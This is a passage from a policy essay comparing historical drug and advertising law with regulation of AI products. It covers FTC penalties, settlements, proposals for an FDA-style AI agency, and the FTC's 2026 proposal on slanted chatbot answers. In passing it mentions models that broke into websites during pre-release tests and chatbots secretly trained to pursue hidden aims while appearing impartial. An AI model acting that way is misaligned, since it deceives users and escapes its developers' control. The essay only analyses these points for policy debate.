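| FTC Act, first violation | $0 | $0 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| EU AI Act | At least $1.5 million | $150 million |

The EU fine remains significant for a company of any size, but it punishes breaches of the AI Act and would not apply to every false advertisement. All these figures may also overstate the actual penalties, since authorities can impose much less than the maximum, as Stanley's judge did.

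One chance in ten may also be too high. If a claim concerns a model that outsiders cannot test, the chance might be one in 100, and every figure in the table would fall by 90%. The odds also depend on what officials look for. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" at the FTC, which still pursues companies that make false claims about their AI but has cut back on cases about what AI products can do. By that account, a company that exaggerates is more likely to face an FTC case than one that sells a harmful product and advertises it accurately.

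### Ten settlements or one trial

The best argument for quick settlements is that they let an agency catch more people. The notes to Rule 410 of the Federal Rules of Evidence quote a legal treatise's view that criminal enforcement in many places "would hardly be possible" without compromises.

Suppose 100 companies are making false claims, and the FTC has enough lawyers either to settle with ten of them for $100,000 each or to take one to trial and win $500,000. With settlements, each company faces a 10% chance of losing $100,000, or $10,000 on average. With a trial, each faces a 1% chance of losing $500,000, or $5,000 on average. Settling deters twice as well and stops ten false claims instead of one, but reaching more settlements adds no deterrence if they cost the companies nothing.

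Trials are also slow, and the government can lose, as it did over the diabetes remedy Banbar. James Feijo, a Rhode Island man, sold what Courthouse News called "snake oil for cancer". The FTC began proceedings against him in 2008 and ordered him to stop certain practices in 2009. The Justice Department sued him in 2010 for allegedly breaking that order, and the court issued its final order nearly five years later.

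Settlements can limit the FTC's ability to fine other companies later. The agency can seek civil penalties from a company that has never signed an order, but only if the company knew that its conduct was deceptive and the FTC has already issued an order "finding" such conduct deceptive, as Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You "$50,120 Per Violation"?* explains. A consent order without findings doesn't meet the second condition. The FTC could rely on older, contested decisions about unsupported advertising, but an AI developer might reply that it learned nothing about testing a chatbot from a case about a painkiller. If the FTC won one contested case about an AI safety claim, it could seek civil penalties for first offences from every company that knew of the decision.

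The agency does litigate. Mufarrige (2026), who heads its consumer protection bureau, said that the agency does "not hesitate" to sue when it cannot get a good settlement, and cited its cases against Ticketmaster, Uber and LA Fitness. None of those cases is about whether an AI product works as advertised.

A consent order may not last, either. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to Mondaq. Some companies may sign a 20-year order hoping that a later FTC will cancel it.

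### What a Notice of Judgment told the public

A $20 fine might still hurt a seller if customers heard about it through a Notice of Judgment. The notice about Jackson's Magic Balsam fills more than a page, mostly with the seller's wording from the bottle, the carton and a circular. The seller claimed that the balsam would stop toothache in one minute and headache in five, and improve the hearing of the deaf. The label disclosed that it contained chloroform and morphine, and the circular told mothers to rub it on the gums of teething children.

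The notice also gives the dates, the court, the route of the shipment and the jury's verdict. It doesn't give a chemical analysis or describe the evidence the jury heard. A mother who read it would learn that a court had found the medicine misbranded, but not why the claims were false or whether the medicine was dangerous. Stanley's notice was more useful because it included the chemists' findings.

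Delay was the bigger weakness. Officials obtained Sheppard's Magic liniment in November 1931, but the FDA notice is dated February 1934. In the mineral oil case, the gap was about four years. In that time, a seller could have sold his stock or changed the label.

Few buyers probably read government supplements, and the American Medical Association did more to reach them. Its Propaganda Department published pamphlets and posters, sent speakers to state fairs and answered tens of thousands of letters about quack remedies, according to Smithsonian magazine.

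### Did the case ruin Stanley?

The popular story, which Llewellyn repeats without a source, is that the case ended Stanley's business. Smithsonian magazine also says he paid the fine and closed, but qualifies its account with "As the story goes". Pharmacy Times says he slipped away "a wealthy man", an outcome that would have done little to deter other sellers.

Even if Stanley did close soon afterwards, the notice may not have been the reason. He was about 62, by his own account, and may have retired. Snake oil had also received bad publicity before. Hastings quotes a Chicago medical journal that mocked a travelling quack's rattlesnake oil in 1882, and Stanley sold his liniment successfully for decades after that. Advertisements or Providence business directories from after 1916 might show when he stopped trading, but none of these accounts cites any.

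### A public record of tested AI claims

Publicity could work better for AI, because many customers are businesses that compare products before buying, and a searchable record costs little to publish. That record would have to contain more than most Notices of Judgment did.

The FTC's public notice on Workado is a fair start because it gives both the advertised and the tested accuracy and confirms that the tested figure applies to AI-written text. It omits the number of texts tested, the detector's version, the tester's name and the rate of false accusations.

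A full entry would include the claim and its date, the version and settings tested, and enough detail about the test for someone else to repeat it. It would report each kind of error separately, with a margin of error, name whoever paid for the test, and include the company's reply. When the company released a new version, the entry would have to show that the old result might no longer apply. A notice that took two years to appear, as Sheppard's did, would probably describe a product no longer on sale.

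The record should include claims that passed testing. If it listed only failures, an untested product would look as good as one that had passed a hard test, and companies would have another reason to keep testers away.

Settlements could supply some of the entries. The FTC's rules already allow a company to admit findings of fact, and a company that refused might still agree to publish the test results without conceding that it broke the law. It would probably resist, because its customers' lawyers could use the results against it.

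## Objections: too weak to prevent harm, too open to abuse

A published test result can warn the next buyer, but it can't help someone the product has already injured. In 1937 a medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the government could punish its maker only for the label. People who want sellers to prove a product safe before they sell it often cite that case. Other critics think the government already has too much power over claims, because officials who decide which claims are false can target speech they dislike.

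### A poison with the wrong name

Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, saved many lives in the 1930s. There was a market for a liquid version, but the drug was hard to dissolve. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the result as Elixir Sulfanilamide. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, neither the company nor its chemist tested the mixture for toxicity before 240 gallons went on the market.

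Reports of deaths began less than a month later. Most victims were ill for one to three weeks, with intense pain, vomiting, convulsions and kidney failure. The FDA sent out much of its field force to find every bottle. Inspectors found some prescriptions missing and others altered or destroyed. One doctor denied prescribing the drug until the bottle turned up on his patient's grave.

The inspectors recovered most of the stock. About six gallons had killed 107 people, many of them children. At that rate, the full 240 gallons would have killed about 4,300.

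The government charged the company with mislabelling. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. Junod also mentions "a host of other labeling violations", which retellings often omit, so prosecutors might have had a case even if the company had called the product a solution. Still, every charge she describes was about the label. The 1906 Act required no safety test, and diethylene glycol was not one of the eleven ingredients that a label had to declare.

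The fine was $26,000, or about $243 for each death, and was the largest anyone ever paid under the Act. The maximum was $300 per count even for repeat offenders, so the fine must have covered at least 87 counts.

A very small test would have exposed the danger. Of the patients investigators could trace, about three in ten died. If the company had given the elixir to ten animals as sensitive as people, the chance that all ten would survive would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Testing before sale works well against harms this common, but even a careful trial could miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

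Label law also failed to control Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt that one physician called "wonderfully effective in rupturing the appendix". The package accurately described it as a natural combination of minerals. After at least 13 unsuccessful court appearances, the proprietor switched to radio, which the 1906 Act did not cover. Advertisements there recommended the crystals for high blood pressure, arthritis and liver trouble.

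### What sellers had to prove before sale

Congress had been arguing over a replacement for the 1906 Act for about five years when the elixir deaths pushed it to act. Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to send the FDA an application describing the drug's ingredients, manufacture and proposed label, and the tests showing that it was safe to use as the label directed. If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The agency could extend that period to 180 days and could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate.

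The rule favoured sellers when officials were slow, but a company still had to test its product for toxicity before applying. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

That changed in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. The 1938 law had therefore largely succeeded, but the scandal pushed Congress to pass stalled amendments that dealt mainly with whether drugs worked.

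Since then a company has needed "substantial evidence" that a new drug has the effect its label promises. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and the company must wait for the FDA to approve the drug. In a well-controlled study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a dummy pill or an older treatment. Nobody described such a comparison at the trial over Save the Baby, a croup mixture.

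The 1962 law still regulates claims, but Congress moved the check on them from after the sale to before it. The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, and a company that wants to advertise another use needs evidence for that use too.

It also applied the new standard to drugs that companies had introduced since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help review them, and panels of experts evaluated the products. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products in the review effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending.

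About 31% of the products failed, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. This is strong evidence that even professional buyers can't identify useless products by experience. However, "not effective" meant only that the evidence did not show an effect, so some of the rejected drugs may have helped some patients. The review was also slow, and the FDA still had not settled every case more than 20 years after the amendments.

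### Vitamins, herbs and ephedra

Dietary supplements are an example of products that the law leaves mostly unchecked until after they are sold. Under a 1994 law, a company can sell vitamins and herbs without proving to the FDA that they work. It must notify the agency in advance about some new ingredients and explain why it expects them to be safe, but ingredients that were already on the market don't need approval.

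A supplement's label may say that the product supports a function of the body, but not that it treats a disease. The company must have evidence for the claim, notify the FDA within 30 days of first using it, and print a disclaimer saying that the agency has not evaluated it. Clark Stanley could probably sell snake oil capsules today to "support joint comfort", provided that they contained snake oil and he had some evidence for the claim.

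If a supplement turns out to be dangerous, the FDA has to justify removing it. Ephedra, an herb sold for weight loss and energy, was linked to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997, but a ban took effect only in 2004. Under the rules for new drugs, sellers would have had to prove that ephedra was safe before anyone could buy it.

Requiring approval before sale doesn't catch every danger either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Most supplements are also less dangerous than ephedra. If every maker of vitamin D had to run its own clinical trials, the pills would cost more and customers would gain little.

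### An FDA for algorithms

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for software in 2016, in *An FDA for Algorithms*. He argued that learning algorithms resemble drugs, because even their makers may be unable to predict or explain what they do, and because people harmed by them may struggle to trace the cause. He therefore expected lawsuits to work poorly. Tutt's agency would set standards for many algorithms and require disclosure for some. It would keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

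The idea later reached Congress. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of very large models take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers that skipped it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill is weaker than drug law because it requires testing but sets no standard the models must meet.

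The best argument for approval is that some harms cannot be undone. If a chatbot helped somebody release a dangerous virus, a refund or a 20-year order would be little use. Policing claims also leaves a large gap, because a company that says nothing about safety has made no safety claim to check. Similarly, Massengill could have sold the same poison under a truthful name.

But a check at the point of sale would come too late for some AI risks. The models that broke into websites in 2026 did so during tests, before release. Drug law addresses the equivalent problem by requiring permission for trials on people. An AI agency would need some authority over how developers test a model, and perhaps over how they use it internally.

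Delay is the most common objection to approval. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and he argued that patients had lost good drugs along with bad ones. New drugs became rarer in Britain too, so the amendments may not explain the whole fall. The delay could be worse for AI. If a developer finished a new version every six weeks and a review took 180 days, it would have finished four more versions by the time the agency approved the first.

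The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that use AI. It can approve a plan for future software changes along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. This works best when the device has a narrow job, such as finding tumours on a scan. A general chatbot may acquire abilities that the plan doesn't cover.

It is also unclear what a chatbot should have to achieve. A trial of a blood-pressure drug measures blood pressure, but people use the same chatbot for homework, contracts and advice about chest pain. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies are involved in building and deploying one system. They thought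 better tests could overcome some of these problems.

Another problem is that the cost of approval favors large companies. If approval cost $5 million, an invented figure, that would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with $50 billion, 1% for one with $500 million, and all of it for a start-up with $5 million. The therapy chatbot Woebot closed while it was seeking FDA approval, which shows that the danger to small firms is real. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit AI development.

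Some of these objections apply just as much to policing claims, and others hardly apply at all.

| Objection to approval | Does it also apply to policing claims? |
|---|---|
| Delay | Hardly. The product can go on sale while the company gathers evidence for the claim. |
| Cost | Partly. Only companies that make a claim have to pay for evidence. |
| Frequent updates | Yes. Evidence about an old version may not support a claim about the new one. |
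| No agreed measure of success | Partly. A company that advertises a figure has chosen its own measure, but "safe" brings the problem back. |
| Advantage to large firms | Partly. A small firm can sell without the claim, but it can't compete on safety that it cannot afford to prove. |

Policing claims is cheaper and less disruptive mainly because it requires less of developers. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a tool that summarises meetings. But when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the savings look small compared with the possible harm, and a rule that depends on what the developer chooses to say about it seems inadequate.

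### The FTC's theory of "distorted" answers

Policing claims is in one respect a more delicate power than approving products, because it makes officials judges of what companies say. The FTC set off an argument about that power in July 2026 by proposing to treat some politically slanted AI answers as consumer deception.

The proposal began with President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which told the FTC to explain how federal law on deception applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, after both of the agency's commissioners voted to publish it for comment.

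Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask or expect, within technical limits. Users therefore expect truthful and accurate answers. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another aim misleads them, and it violates section 5 if the difference matters to their decisions. The FTC's example is a company that slants factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

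If a chatbot invents a fact because of the limits of the technology, the FTC does not treat the mistake as deception, but a company that misstates how often this happens may still be liable. Liability for such misstatements is a conventional part of the proposal, since Texas had already used its own consumer law to challenge Pieces Technologies over its claimed hallucination rate.

A company could avoid liability by disclosing its other aims, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the disclosure would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the system departed from what users expect.

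The FTC also criticised Colorado's revised AI law, which takes effect in January 2027. It argued that a developer worried about liability for discrimination might quietly alter accurate answers to even out results between groups. It added that complying with state law would be no defence, and that federal law might override a state law that required such deception. Arnold & Porter note that a state's discrimination rules could arguably coexist with honest disclosure to users.

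Part of this is defensible. The FTC said in its announcement that hidden ideological aims may contradict what companies tell customers about how well their systems suit various tasks. PPC Land reports that the FTC also cited a figure from a Forbes column that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking. If that is even roughly right, users have little chance of noticing a slant themselves.

The theory is most convincing when the hidden aim is money. If a company advertised its chatbot's shopping advice as impartial but trained the chatbot to favour shops that pay a commission, customers would rightly feel cheated. The FTC could prove the case from contracts and training instructions without deciding which products are best.

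### "What the Supreme Court calls editing"

Political slant is much harder to define. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on free expression and technology, told the FTC that no neutral version of a chatbot exists for a company to distort. After its first training, a model only continues text and may ramble without answering the question. Developers then train it further, often by having people choose which of several answers they prefer, and those choices reflect their values. Removing the influence of all those choices would make the product worse without making it purely factual.

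The groups also argued that the FTC had reversed the usual rule, which is that a company that makes a false claim about its product has to stop making the claim. Under the proposal, a company that had described its chatbot as accurate would have to build it to the FTC's idea of accuracy or publish a disclaimer about its own ideology.

This slightly overstates the difference, because a company could presumably also stop advertising accuracy, and the FTC has always been able to act on what an advertisement implies. But according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC treats the expectation of accuracy as part of AI's basic appeal. If so, a company might find it very hard to withdraw the claim by changing its advertisements.

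In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objected on constitutional grounds: "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing." He relied on decisions that protect video games and social media companies' choices about what to display. None of the Supreme Court decisions he cites is about chatbots, so he is partly predicting how the Court would treat them. He gave the example of Truthly, a chatbot with an openly Catholic outlook that also promises to tell users the truth. An official who thought the promise outweighed the disclosure could treat a religious chatbot as falsely advertised because it gives religious answers.

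In 2004 campaigners had asked the FTC to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the chair, declined because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, and he thought the First Amendment left that job to the public.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed with the FTC that a patchwork of state rules threatens innovation. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counted more than 1,800 AI-related laws pending across the country. But the institute opposed "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government and doubted that the FTC could show deception, since most chatbots already carry notices about their answers.

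The FTC received more than 300 comments on the policy, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. But America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the agency to adopt it "in full", arguing that people who buy a product advertised as reliable would not expect it to favour liberal positions. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the FTC was treating a chatbot's answers like a supplement's medical claims, and called this "an absurd comparison".

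The FTC offered little evidence for its central assumption about what users expect. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF pointed out that it cited no survey or complaint data, although the FTC reminds companies in the same document that they must have evidence for their claims. The company slogans it quoted don't establish what users expect either. xAI called its chatbot Grok "truth-seeking" and Anthropic called Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and a customer could reasonably expect those two products to behave differently.

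The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register lists the statement as a proposal. Even a final version would not create a new offence. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments on one. The agency would still have to bring a case under section 5 to punish a company, and a court could reject its theory. But a company may change its product to avoid the expense of litigation.

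### Why advertisements get less protection

In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. But the First Amendment does not protect lies in advertisements, under a rule the Court set out in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980).

New York had banned electricity companies from advertising that encouraged people to use more power. The Court struck down the ban using a four-step test. The advertisement must concern something lawful and must not be misleading. If it passes that step, the government needs a substantial reason for restricting it, and the restriction must directly serve that reason and go no further than necessary. Saving energy was a good enough reason, but the ban went too far because it also covered advertisements for electrical devices that would save energy.

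A misleading advertisement fails at the first step, and the government does not have to satisfy the other three. If Workado's "98 percent" accuracy figure for its detector was false, the company had no right to advertise it and could not have defended it by arguing that the FTC's interest was too weak or that a ban on the figure was too broad.

Many claims are neither plainly true nor plainly false, and a federal appeals court considered some of them in *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999). Supplement sellers wanted to say, for example, that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of some cancers and that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. The FDA refused to allow the claims because scientists did not sufficiently agree about them. The court held that the agency could not ban claims that were only potentially misleading without first considering whether a disclaimer would fix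 them.

For the vitamins, the court suggested a disclaimer explaining that researchers had studied foods containing antioxidants, and that something else in those foods might have produced the benefit. A developer has a similar gap in its evidence if its chatbot blocked 99.9% of test requests but most of those requests were blunt. After *Pearson*, it could argue that the government should let it publish the figure with a sentence explaining which requests it used.

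Under the court's ruling, the FDA could still ban a qualified claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or if the agency could show that a disclaimer would not stop people from being misled. Few people will work out from a note about "blunt requests" that a patient attacker might succeed one time in ten, so an AI developer may have to state that figure as well.

The rule on misleading advertisements also limits how much of its own proposal the FTC can defend. Arnold & Porter expect the agency to tell critics that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgement. That is a good answer if a company's sales page promises neutrality and its records show that it trained its chatbot for the opposite, but a weaker one if the only evidence of deception is that officials dislike the chatbot's account of American history, because that account is not an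 advertisement.

### Marking answers against a key

Checking an advertised accuracy figure also requires judging a product's answers, but the tester can judge them against known facts. Whoever tests Workado's detector already knows whether a person or an AI wrote each text, so a Republican and a Democrat would mark its answers the same way.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make a similar distinction. They say accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that sorts medical scans with known diagnoses, a less clear one for a system that rates job applicants, and no coherent meaning for a chatbot as a whole. Individual claims in a chatbot's answers can be right or wrong, but the groups compare the chatbot itself to a search engine, which they say can't be called "accurate" in general.

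That seems right about a chatbot in general, but a company can make a narrower claim, such as that its chatbot answers 95% of income tax questions correctly. If two tax experts marked 1,000 answers against the published rules and disagreed about ten, their disagreement would change the score by at most one percentage point. If the company instead advertised that the chatbot was fair about abortion, two markers with different politics might disagree about hundreds of answers, and the result would depend mostly on who marked them.

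The remedy also differs, because the FTC let Workado go on selling its detector as long as it stopped making accuracy claims without evidence. The company did not have to change any of the detector's verdicts or say anything about its own values. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, who oppose the July proposal, accept this kind of case as proper consumer protection and suggest that developers could use test results to support the claims they choose to make. The courts have long resisted official rulings on opinion, as in *McAnnulty*, the 1902 case about healing by mail.

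Some claims fall in between, such as a company's claim that its chatbot is "politically neutral." The FTC could ask what the company means and what evidence it has, such as ratings by people with different politics, without ruling on which answers are neutral. But somebody would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and an official who disliked the company could always reject it. The slogan might also be vague enough to count as puffery, in which case the FTC should take no action.

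Even under a clear standard, officials can choose their targets for political reasons. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration, appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes to the FTC's proposal, often as an example of bias. The FTC did not mention that Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when he disliked Grok's answers. In June 2026, Techdirt reported that the FTC had sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation violated the First Amendment. Techdirt is a fierce critic of the administration, but the court ruling is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint.

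An investigation can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, which still has to pay lawyers, hand over documents and explain itself to investors. The FTC could reduce suspicion of favouritism by sending the same questions to every large developer that makes the same kind of claim. Its industry-wide rounds of questions in the 1970s were expensive. A round about one specific claim, such as the share of dangerous requests a chatbot refuses, would be much cheaper, partly because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.
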